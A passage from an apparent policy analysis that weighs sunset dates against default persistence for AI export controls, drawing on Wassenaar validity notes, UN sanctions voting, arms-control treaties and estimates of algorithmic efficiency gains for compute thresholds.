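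A sunset date makes switching back automatic, which is why Listokin recommends using more of them. Listokin also suggests a "penalty sunset", under which an unpleasant rule takes over if legislators fail to act. For an export control, that could be a stricter licence requirement. Exporters could no longer escape the control by blocking its renewal, so *a* would rise. But if the body failed to act on an unwarranted control, the stricter rule would increase the harm from keeping it.

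Some regulators have had to defend the experimental approach in court. According to *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, judges have arguably discouraged US financial agencies from counting what they learn from a provisional rule as one of its benefits. The article finds no principled basis for excluding this benefit. A drafter who has to justify a temporary AI control can reasonably include it too, if someone will collect the information and use it at renewal.

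Critics dispute that condition. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In the model, the extreme version of this criticism is that renewal does not depend on merit. If the body renews 70% of controls whether or not they are warranted, the break-even is only about 0.22, and expiry is worth choosing only for controls whose lapse would do very little harm.

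In Gersen's evidence on American statutes, neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. So r is probably well above zero in many settings and below one, which is too wide a range to settle the choice.

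A temporary control can also distort the evidence officials use to decide whether to renew it. Gersen notes that people respond differently to a rule they expect to end. A foreign customer who expects a chip control to expire in a year may postpone an order instead of finding another supplier. At renewal, officials would see few lost customers and conclude that the control did little damage to business, although a permanent version might drive many customers away. Companies may also put off expensive security work that they would do under a lasting rule, which makes the control look less effective than it could be. Gersen expects temporary rules to teach more when the useful information comes from outside sources, such as scientific research. Better tests of what AI models can do are one example, because they can improve whether or not companies change their behaviour.

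### Lobbying and unstable expectations

Each sunset date also gives interested parties another chance to lobby. Exporters may try to block a warranted renewal, which lowers a, while companies that the control protects from competition may press for an unwarranted one, which raises r. If a falls to 0.5 and r rises to 0.6 in the starting case, the expected loss from expiry is 0.30L + 0.24C and the break-even drops to about 0.27.

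James Madison worried about lobbying near sunset dates, but Gersen doubts that temporary laws produce more of it overall. A short-lived benefit is worth less, so each lobby has less reason to spend money on it. But the lower price may attract smaller groups that could not have afforded to lobby for a permanent law. Repeated renewals can also make lobbyists more honest, because officials who discover that a company misled them can punish it at the next renewal. This benefit could be considerable for AI, where developers often know more about their models than regulators do.

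Indefinite controls also attract lobbying. Exporters can press for removal at any time, and other companies can press to keep the control. A sunset date concentrates the lobbying around the expiry date and changes which side benefits if the government doesn't act.

The objection about expectations is harder to answer. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that companies usually cannot recover what they have spent on an investment but can often delay it, which makes such investment especially sensitive to risk. A sunset date adds a risk, because the control could vanish before a company benefits from complying with it. A chipmaker may therefore hesitate to design a compliant version for export, and a data-centre operator may hesitate to pay for secure storage of model weights. This loss arises even if the body eventually makes the right decision, so a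 drafter should add it to the expected loss for expiry. It will be small if companies can predict the renewal from published criteria, and larger if they have to guess how politics will affect the decision.

Some effects of a control can outlast it, which lowers L. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can influence behaviour after they expire, including behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. A company that has built secure storage for its models may well keep using it. This is less reassuring when one company's decision can do most of the damage.

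### Keeping a choice open

The main theoretical support for keeping controls by default comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally place some restriction on an activity that may do irreversible damage. Claude Henry published a closely related result that year.

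Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Nobody can undo the development. The later benefits of each use are uncertain now, but the planner will know them before the second decision. Preserving the land leaves both uses available, and developing it leaves only one. The value of keeping the choice open is

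E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the result of committing to the use that looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, because a planner who waits can always make the choice that looked best at the start. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher notes that generations of analysts, Fisher included, simply replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages and so missed this value.

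Listokin's figures for an irreversible policy can also describe the choice to lift a control. Keeping the control yields $50 a year. Lifting it costs $20, cannot be undone, and yields either $120 a year, with a probability of 0.6, or nothing. That averages $72 a year, more than keeping the control yields. A government that learns the outcome first can lift the control only in the good case, which raises the average to $92. Over all future years, Listokin values lifting at once at $700 and waiting a year to learn the outcome at about $874.

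The $874 value of waiting assumes that the government will lift the control if doing so turns out to be safe, which may not happen under default persistence. If removal has only a 20% chance of success and the control otherwise stays for good, the same arithmetic puts the value of waiting at about $579, less than that of lifting the control immediately. Waiting is the better choice only if removal has a better than 53% chance of success. Because an option has no value if nobody exercises it, the argument from irreversibility supports keeping a control while people study the danger, but gives little support to an indefinite listing that nobody examines again.

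The argument does raise L. If a control lapses through an oversight and something irreversible follows, the government loses the chance to act on what it learns later. If it keeps a control by mistake, it still has that chance, although it may be slow to use it.

Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should in effect buy an option to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. For an export control, the premium is the trade and research the country gives up in the meantime, and a drafter has to ask whether the option is worth that much.

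The 2006 article treats catastrophic harm separately from irreversible harm. A country may recover from a catastrophe, and a permanent loss may be minor. Either kind of harm can make L large, but only irreversible harm creates the option value in Fisher's model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the basic result holds more widely than people had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

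### Weights, chips and reports

AI controls differ greatly in how much a government can recover after a mistaken lapse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the file anywhere in the world, and restoring the control will not bring the copies back. A lapse in a chip control is partly recoverable. Chips delivered during the gap will keep working, but the government can stop later shipments, and an AI developer who wants to stay at the frontier will need more chips. A lapse in a reporting duty is the easiest to repair. Officials lose some early warning, but they can later require developers to report what they trained during the gap.

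Suppose that keeping any of these controls by mistake does 10 units of harm (C), and that going without a warranted control does 10 units of harm a year. If officials restore the reporting duty after three months, L is 2.5 and the ratio of L to C is 0.25. If they restore the chip control after six months, L is 5 and the ratio is 0.5. Both ratios are below the break-even of 0.67, so expiry is better even if the body renews half of all unwarranted controls. If a dangerous model's weights escape and do harm for ten years, L is 100 and the ratio is 10. Expiry would then be better only if the body completed more than about 98% of warranted renewals.

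This calculation assumes that somebody would release dangerous weights during the gap. Many developers keep their weights secret for commercial reasons and would do so without a legal control. If the chance of a harmful release during the gap were one in ten, the expected value of L would fall from 100 to 10, and the ratio would fall to 1. That is still above 0.67 but below the 1.78 that applies when the body never renews unwarranted controls, so the choice would depend on how well the renewal process works.

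The permanence of a release can also end the case for a control on weights. Once an equally capable model is freely available, the control can no longer prevent that release, and p falls sharply for models of the same ability. A control on more capable models may still be warranted. A drafter who makes controls on weights persist because releases are permanent therefore needs a way to remove models from the control once equally capable ones are freely available.

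### Permanent losses from keeping a control

Keeping a control that should have ended can also do lasting damage. The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible, for example when companies buy equipment that has only one use. A foreign customer who cannot buy American chips may build data centres around another supplier's products and rewrite software to run on them. When the control ends, the customer has little reason to pay to switch back. By then, researchers who moved abroad may have settled there, and a foreign supplier that grew on the diverted orders may have become a lasting competitor.

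If a mistaken retention permanently drives away business worth 10 units a year, C rises from 10 to 100 at a discount rate of 10%. For the chip control, the ratio of L to C then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which strengthens the case for expiry. For the weights, where L is also 100, the ratio falls from 10 to 1, so irreversibility alone no longer decides the default.

Listokin's calculations lead to a similar conclusion. If only lifting the control is irreversible, waiting is better. But if the government cannot reverse either choice for four years, lifting the control at once is worth about $837 and keeping it is worth about $775. When both choices are equally hard to reverse, the option value largely cancels out and the government should choose the policy with the better average result. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only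 moves forward. Both sides of a dispute over AI controls can therefore describe their preferred mistake as the reversible one, so a drafter has to ask how large each permanent loss would be.

A control may drive customers abroad while it is still warranted, but that would happen under either default, so C should include only the further losses from keeping the control too long. A sunset date might reduce these losses if customers believe the control will end on that date, because some will wait until then before committing to another supplier. If they expect the body to extend the control every year, they have no reason to wait.

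The two permanent losses may also differ greatly in size. If published weights could help someone cause a pandemic, L could be thousands of times larger than any plausible loss of sales, and the break-even ratios would hardly matter. If the worst likely result is that a foreign company gets a slightly better image classifier, lost sales could easily be the greater harm. People who disagree about AI controls often disagree about these magnitudes, and legal theory won't settle that disagreement. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, find no sound theory of how law and innovation relate, only rival protective and permissive approaches that developed in practice.

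A law that covers weights, chips and reporting duties can set different defaults for them. On the illustrative figures, a single sunset date would suit the chip control and the reporting duty, but for the weights it could lead to a loss that renewing the control later would not repair.

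## Deciding who must agree to renew or remove a control

The effect of a default depends on the voting rule. Under consensus, a single objector can end a listing that expires by default by blocking its renewal, or preserve a listing that continues by default by blocking its removal.

### The same vote under each default

The table shows how many of Wassenaar's 42 members would have to refuse to agree to block a decision under each voting rule. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so the other rows are hypothetical.

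| Voting rule | Default persistence | Default expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 state can keep a listing | 1 state can end it |
| Two-thirds (28 votes) | 15 states can keep it | 15 states can end it |
| Simple majority (22 votes) | 21 states can keep it | 21 states can end it |
| One official decides | The official can keep it by doing nothing | The official can end it by doing nothing |

If each of the 42 states independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none would object is 0.98^42, or about 43%, whether the proposal was to renew a listing or to remove one. So under default expiry, 57% of warranted listings would lapse at their sunset date, and under default persistence, 57% of attempts to remove an unwarranted listing would fail. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Wassenaar Agreement Meeting* (2000) lists 33 members in 2000, and with that many states the chance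 of consensus would be 51%.

In the model of the two mistakes, *a* (the chance that a warranted renewal succeeds) and *d* (the chance that an unwarranted control is removed) would then both be 0.43, so they cancel out. If the body never renews an unwarranted control, expiry is better whenever L/C is below (1 − p)/p. For a control with a 60% chance of still being warranted, the break-even value of L/C is 0.67.

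Under a two-thirds vote, a proposal would fail only if 15 states objected. If each state independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the probability of that would be less than one in 500 trillion. Almost every warranted renewal and justified removal would succeed, so the list would look much the same whether controls expired or continued by default.

A lower voting threshold also lets more unwarranted renewals pass. Suppose a control is out of date and each state independently has a 30% chance of opposing its renewal. The renewal would almost certainly fail under consensus, but it would pass about 74% of the time under a two-thirds rule. Consensus stops nearly all unwarranted renewals, but it also blocks many warranted ones.

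Governments tend to object together because they belong to alliances, share intelligence and protect similar industries. Suppose the 42 states form six blocs of seven, and each bloc objects as a whole 2% of the time. The chance of consensus is then about 89%, higher than if states objected independently, because fewer decisions have any objection. A two-thirds vote is more likely to fail, since three blocs are enough to defeat it, but that would still happen only about once in 6,500 votes.

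The actual blocs are less even. Twenty-six of Wassenaar's 42 members belong to the European Union. Under a two-thirds rule, they could block any proposal by voting together, and with two more states they could pass any proposal over the objections of the United States, Japan and Russia. A single state that always objects makes consensus impossible but hardly affects a two-thirds vote.

A two-thirds vote still has a drawback for a regime. Each member applies the common list through its own law, so a state that lost the vote could decline to carry out the decision. If that state were the main producer, the listing would achieve little. Consensus gives each government a reason to enforce what it has accepted. This argument for consensus is much weaker inside one country, where a department that loses a vote still has to follow the regulation.

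### Wassenaar's experiment with default expiry

In the late 1990s, Wassenaar's members attached sunset dates, called validity notes, to a few entries on their control list. Four of these notes appear in *Relevant Portions of the WA-LIST*, an extract from the December 1999 list, and each required unanimous consent for renewal. They covered machine tools, technology for diamond-like carbon (a hard coating), expert systems, and a limit on encryption software.

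The encryption limit was the most contested. The list controlled products that scramble data with a secret key longer than 56 bits, but the Cryptography Note exempted products sold in ordinary shops or online if they met five conditions. One condition, in paragraph d, was that the key could not exceed 64 bits. A 128-bit product therefore remained controlled even if anyone could buy it over the counter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so such a product was vastly harder to break than a 64-bit one.

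The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia complained on its page *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998* that 33 nations had "bowed to US demands" in accepting this. But the members had also agreed that paragraph d, "as it applies to 'software'", would be valid only until 3 December 2000.

That date was easy to miss because the limit was on page 75 of the 1999 list and its validity note was on page 187. Harris (2001), in *Re: Wassenaar question*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, recalled that he had found the two-year term in a Canadian government notice in 1999 but could not find it on Wassenaar's own site. Harris had immediately understood the significance of the unanimity rule and had asked the other subscribers how to make sure that consent was "nowhere near unanimous".

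The plenary of 30 November and 1 December 2000 deleted the limit two days before it was due to expire. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2000) lists the deletion of paragraph d and its validity note. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Strategic Trade and Foreign Policy Controls* also reports that the members "agreed to delete" the restriction.

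The validity note applied only to software, so a lapse would have left the 64-bit limit in place for hardware, whereas the deletion removed it for both. The sunset date probably helped members agree to the deletion, since a government that wanted to keep the software limit would have lost it two days later if even one other member had refused to renew it. This is an inference from the rules, because the published texts do not record each government's position.

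A second encryption clause in the same list allows an unusually close comparison. The members promised to review the 56-bit threshold for the main control by the same date, 3 December 2000, but set no sunset date for it. The 2000 plenary removed the promise and left the threshold at 56 bits, whereas the encryption limit with a sunset date disappeared. But the members may simply have wanted to keep the basic control, and a review clause can also lead to change. They had promised to review the performance threshold for computers too, and in 2000 they raised it from 6,500 to 28,000 million theoretical operations per second.

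American exporters waited another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) took effect on 6 June 2002. The rule allowed companies to sell mass-market products with keys over 64 bits to most destinations without a licence. Even then, the company had to submit the product for review and wait 30 days, unless the customer was in the European Union or one of eight other countries. A lapse at Wassenaar would not have prevented the delay, because the American control was a separate listing that stayed in force until the Bureau amended it. Anyone who puts a sunset date in an international list therefore has to check whether the national lists copy the date as well as the entry.

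### What became of the other three notes

| Entry | Sunset date in the 1999 list | Later sunset dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools (2.B.1) | 5 December 2000 | 5 December 2001, then 31 May 2002 | Members deleted the validity note in 2002 and kept the entry |
| Diamond-like carbon technology (2.E.3.f) | 1 December 2000 | 5 December 2001, then 5 December 2003 | Members deleted the validity note in 2003 and kept the control |
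| Expert systems (4.D.3.b) | 1 November 2000 | None | Members deleted the entry at the 2000 plenary |
| 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption software | 3 December 2000 | None | Members deleted the limit at the 2000 plenary |

The machine-tool entry shows that a cap on renewals can have little effect. In December 2000 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members told their technical experts to look, "as a matter of high priority", for better criteria for controlling these tools. On that condition, they extended the entry for a year "without the possibility for further extension" (*WA-LIST (00) 1*, 2000).

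The September 2001 meeting moved to November after the attacks on New York and Washington, and that year's review of the lists did not end until 5 July 2002, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Explanatory Note* (2010). The members extended the entry again after all, to 31 May 2002. They then dropped the sunset date, according to the Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2002). They also took machine tools off the Sensitive List, a shorter list of items that call for extra vigilance, which looks like part of a bargain.

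The Wassenaar members broke no rule, because they had set the cap by consensus and could lift it by consensus. A cap binds a body only if changing it is harder than granting one more renewal, and at Wassenaar both required consensus. For a national control, the legislature can set a cap that the agency has no power to lift.

The control on diamond-like carbon also became indefinite, though more quietly, after about five years as a temporary control. Its first known sunset date was 1 November 1999, given in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statements of Understanding and Validity Notes* from the 1998 list. The members renewed the control three times, and the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2003) records the deletion of the validity note.

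Expert systems, which apply rules written down by human specialists, were a form of AI popular in the 1980s. Wassenaar's entry on them was therefore a control on AI software with a sunset date, two decades before the American listing of geospatial software that Akin Gump called the first of its kind. It is unclear whether the entry lapsed or the members ended it. Its sunset date was 1 November 2000, and the plenary that deleted it opened 29 days later. Unless the members had renewed it, the entry had already expired when they deleted it.

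That mismatch was avoidable. In 1999, the sunset date for diamond-like carbon also fell a month before the plenary that could renew the control. A sunset date should fall long enough after the renewal meeting to allow a second attempt.

None of the four controls is known to have ended because one state blocked a renewal that the rest wanted. Under the assumptions of the simple example, with 33 members each having a 2% chance of objecting to a renewal, there was only a 14% chance that all three renewals of the carbon control would succeed, as they did. Either the members objected less often than that or, more likely, they traded one entry against another until everyone could agree, on terms that are not in the public record.

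### Exemptions that expire, and later notes

In 2000 the members also put a sunset date on new exemptions that loosened the list. These covered certain radio equipment operating in frequency bands allocated by the International Telecommunication Union, and were valid until 5 December 2001. Unless the members renewed them by consensus, the exemptions of December 1998 would come back into force.

This device is useful because a failed vote led back to a known earlier text instead of leaving a gap. Drafters can do the same for a control by having a milder listing replace a strict one when it expires. For example, a duty to notify the government could replace a duty to obtain a licence. One objector could then weaken the control but not abolish it.

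The members found validity notes useful enough to keep adding them. By May 2002 they had attached notes to new entries on drones and ultra-wideband radio equipment, and in December 2003 they attached notes to three more, including one on spray cooling for electronics. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2005) adds notes on infrared sensors and the cameras that contain them. As with the coffee agreement, a limited term may have made governments with doubts more willing to accept a new control.

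Validity notes later became rare, either because the members no longer favoured them or because few entries still needed them. By December 2022, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) contained only one. It made entry 9.E.3.a.2.e, on engine technology, valid until 31 December 2024, and renewal again required unanimous consent. It is not clear whether the members renewed the entry, let it lapse or made it indefinite. The last plenary before the sunset date closed on 5 December 2024 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2024), and either Russia or Ukraine could have ended the entry by voting against renewal.

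### Consensus during a war

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which makes decisions by consensus. Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and other EU members responded by adopting national lists for some emerging technologies, and the note warns of fragmentation among the participating countries.

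The veto has slowed change but not stopped it. The members agreed amendments in December 2022. The United States put these into its rules through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023). The European Commission (2025) describes the changes the regimes adopted in 2024 as "restricted in number" because of Russia's behaviour.

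At the plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025, the members, including Russia, revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed a few others. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, they also continued a "comprehensive and systematic review" of both lists. Revisions and removals like these may be easier to agree on than new controls on advanced technology, such as the American proposal on geospatial software that failed in 2022.

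States that wanted more controls found a way to add them without a decision by the whole Wassenaar Arrangement. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) records that in May 2025 all EU member states told the Commission they had accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission could then add those items to the EU's list. This lets like-minded governments adopt a common control quickly, but exporters in the remaining countries do not have to follow it.

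Because entries stayed on the list by default, Russia could block new ones but could not remove existing ones by itself. If every entry had carried a validity note, Russia could have ended the common controls one by one as their expiry dates came up, leaving its partners to rely on their national lists.

### The reverse veto

The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions both with and without end dates, under the same voting rule. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on sanctions needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member can therefore stop the Council from imposing sanctions and, if they have no end date, from lifting them. The lawyer David Caron named this second power the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*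 (1993).

In the leading case, Resolution 661 imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after it invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, provided that the ban on buying Iraqi goods would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Ending the ban therefore required a new decision, which any permanent member could veto.

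During the 1990s, France, Russia and China came to favour easing the embargo on Iraq, while the United States and Britain did not. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. One member could thus apply a stricter test than the resolution did. The Council lifted the trade embargo only in May 2003, through Resolution 1483, after an American-led invasion removed the Iraqi government.

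Resolution 687 also required the Council to review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days and decide whether to reduce or lift it. The reviews did not end the embargo. In September 1998 the Council suspended them because Iraq had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors, and the embargo continued.

Caron proposed addressing the problem by writing a different voting rule for ending sanctions into the resolution that imposes them. A permanent member might refuse such a clause, but it would have to do so while it still wanted other members' votes for the sanctions.

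From 2000 the Council more often set time limits on its sanctions. Resolution 1298 imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia in May 2000. The two countries signed a peace agreement that December, and the Council let the embargo expire in May 2001. Under an open-ended resolution, a single permanent member could have kept the embargo in place by vetoing its removal.

A time limit replaces the reverse veto with an ordinary one, because a permanent member can end the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023, thirteen Council members voted to renew the sanctions on people accused of obstructing peace in Mali. China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal, which ended the whole regime. The dispute was partly about the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. Russia had offered to continue the sanctions for a final year without the panel, but no other member voted for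 its draft.

The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the mandate of the panel of experts that reported on violations expired each year unless renewed. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, despite 13 votes in favour. The panel closed at the end of April, and the sanctions remained in force with less information about who was breaking them. This gives drafters of any control a reason to check what happens by default to the monitoring body as well as to the control.

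The Council has also deliberately used the veto to protect a control. Resolution 2231 of 2015 lifted sanctions on Iran under a nuclear agreement, but let any party to that agreement report a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the old sanctions would return. Any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure in August 2025, the vote to continue the relief failed, and the sanctions came back in September. Russia, China and Iran deny that this was lawful, so the procedure restored the sanctions without ensuring that every government would comply.

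### When the whole treaty has a term

A sunset date can also apply to an entire agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, entered into force in March 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. Article X required a conference to decide then whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Ending the treaty was not one of the listed options, although the article has no provision for what would happen if the conference reached no decision.

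Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a decision on extension likely because it required only a majority of the parties, which numbered more than 170 by 1995. If it had required unanimity, and each party had an independent 2% chance of objecting, the chance of agreement would have been only about 3%. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, and its decision recorded that a majority supported doing so. Objectors were presumably more willing to accept this because they knew they would lose a vote.

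In return, the parties agreed to strengthen the treaty's regular reviews and adopted a set of principles on disarmament. But states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers were slow to disarm. The review conferences work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, though the treaty stayed in force. A long first term with a majority vote at the end let the parties make the treaty permanent after 25 years of experience with it.

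New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years. Article XIV allowed the two parties to extend it by no more than five years. They extended it by the full five in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Any further legally binding limit then required a new agreement, and the two countries had not reached one when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

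The treaty lapsed even though only two governments had to agree to renew it, the smallest number possible. The sunset date was not the only cause, since Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023 and inspections had stopped before that. But both governments said after the suspension that they would respect the treaty's numerical limits, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year. Had the treaty continued by default, those limits would have stayed legally binding unless one side withdrew, which is more conspicuous than letting a treaty expire.

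## Setting the length of the term and the test for renewal

A drafter who chooses default expiry still has to decide how long each listing runs and what the body must show to renew it. A short term gives the body more chances to drop outdated controls, but it also makes the body more likely to let a useful one lapse.

Suppose each renewal of a warranted listing succeeds 95% of the time. With a one-year term, the listing must be renewed ten times in ten years, and the chance that every renewal succeeds is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a five-year term, it must be renewed only twice, and the chance is about 90%. To match that with yearly terms, the body would have to complete about 99% of its renewals.

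The longer term is slower to end a control that has outlived its purpose. A control that stops being warranted partway through a term runs on for half a term, on average, before the body has to decide again. Each wrong renewal then adds a full term. If r is again the chance that the body renews an unwarranted control, and T is the length of the term, the control outstays its purpose by an average of

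T × [1/2 + r/(1 − r)]

If the body renews half of all unwarranted controls, this comes to 1.5 years with a one-year term and 7.5 years with a five-year term. Compared with the one-year term, the five-year term cuts the chance of a mistaken lapse over the decade from 40% to 10%, but makes a mistaken retention last five times as long. The longer term is therefore better for a control on model weights, where a lapse may do permanent harm, but worse for a reporting duty that officials could easily restore. The comparison probably makes the one-year term look better than it is, because a body with five times as many renewals to handle is likely to miss a larger share of them.

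### Leaving time for the evidence

The term also has to be long enough to find out whether the control is warranted. The United States and Britain both ban new drugs temporarily while officials assess whether to ban them permanently, but they allow different amounts of time.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can issue an order temporarily banning a substance after considering three of the eight factors for a permanent ban: the pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*, the order lasts up to two years, and courts cannot review it. The DEA can add a third year if proceedings for a permanent ban are pending. Like a 0Y521 extension, the third year depends on a pending proposal and requires no new evidence of danger.

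Until Congress doubled both periods in 2012, a temporary ban could last one year, plus a six-month extension. The DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025) lists 37 substances that the agency banned temporarily between 1985 and May 2013. The agency extended the ban on 32 of them, so in practice the term usually included the extension. The first three substances banned under the new limits, all synthetic cannabinoids, received permanent bans in May 2016, five days before their three years ran out. Three cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that officials took longer partly because the law gave them more time.

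A British temporary class drug order lasts 12 months. In 2014 a minister asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's expert advisers, whether to lengthen this to 24. The council found no strong case for the change, because it had assessed the first three groups of drugs in time for permanent laws to pass within the year (ACMD, 2016). It needed longer to assess a fourth group, stimulants related to methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), and asked the government to remake that order for another 12 months. Bradley (2016), the responsible minister, agreed on both points in *TCDOs and ACMD position on methylphenidate-based NPS*. Ministers later remade a fifth order, on the stimulant methiopropamine, for the same reason.

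The British approach seems better. It sets a term long enough for most assessments and treats an extension as an exception that someone has to request and explain. A drafter can estimate such a term by adding together the time needed to test the technology and the time needed to write and approve a permanent rule.

### Resetting the number

Training methods and data improve so quickly that a compute threshold soon goes out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from the research group Epoch AI, analysed 231 language models and found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year.

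Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations when the body lists it, and the body sets the licensing threshold at that figure, as several AI laws and bills do. If training efficiency triples each year, the same capability will take 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, operations three years later. A developer could then train an equally capable model with less than 4% of the computing and not need a licence, even though the original model still would.

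Threefold a year is now a cautious estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. Epoch AI's newer post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest serious estimate is about sixtyfold, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

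| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time until the threshold is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The MIRI estimate comes closest to what a drafter needs because it tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability, but it is fragile. Epoch AI warns that this method often fits a line through a handful of models and has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Estimates based on larger statistical models have other weaknesses. Companies often do not publish how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy to track progress for long. The common assumption that all developers have equally good methods might also overstate the growth rate as much as ninefold.

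The law could lower the threshold automatically each year. This is a reasonable fallback for a year in which the body fails to act, but it doesn't replace measurement, because the rate written into the law may be wrong. Suppose the law lowers the threshold threefold a year. If the threshold should fall tenfold a year, it will be 37 times too high after three years, compared with 1,000 times too high if nobody had changed it. If it should fall only twofold a year, it will be 3.4 times too low after three years.

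Progress may also not come at a steady rate over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In one comparison with an older design, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and it would slow if runs stopped growing. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so it is very uncertain whether the results apply to a threshold of 10²⁶.

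An outdated compute threshold is a poor reason to end the duty attached to it. As training a dangerous model takes less computing, more people can afford to build one, so the case for a control may become stronger. If the whole listing expired, even models still above the threshold would no longer be covered. Lowering the threshold fixes the problem, and *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise argues that thresholds must come down as training becomes more efficient. The threshold therefore needs resetting every year or so, while the duty can run for much longer.

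Resetting the threshold to a lower number brings in more developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller data centres, and eventually the task would become hopeless. *The Closing Window* gives the example of a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics card. A card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A requirement of 10²⁶ operations would fall to that level in a little over nine years if efficiency tripled each year, and in about four and a half if it rose tenfold each year. The duty should therefore come up for renewal too, well before a limit on training compute becomes unenforceable.

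The body also has to know the threshold's purpose, because that determines whether to lower or raise it. Lowering it makes sense if the control aims at a fixed capability, such as help with a pathogen. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced developers, the threshold should rise with their budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the computing used for notable models, or about 69-fold over three years. After three years, the first purpose could require a threshold 27 times lower, and the second a threshold 69 times higher.

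### How much the supporters must prove

A sunset date forces a control's supporters to act, but leaves open how strong their case must be. The model of the two mistakes gives an answer. If p is the chance that the control is still warranted, dropping it has an expected loss of pL and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The body should renew when the first is larger, which means when

p > C/(L + C)

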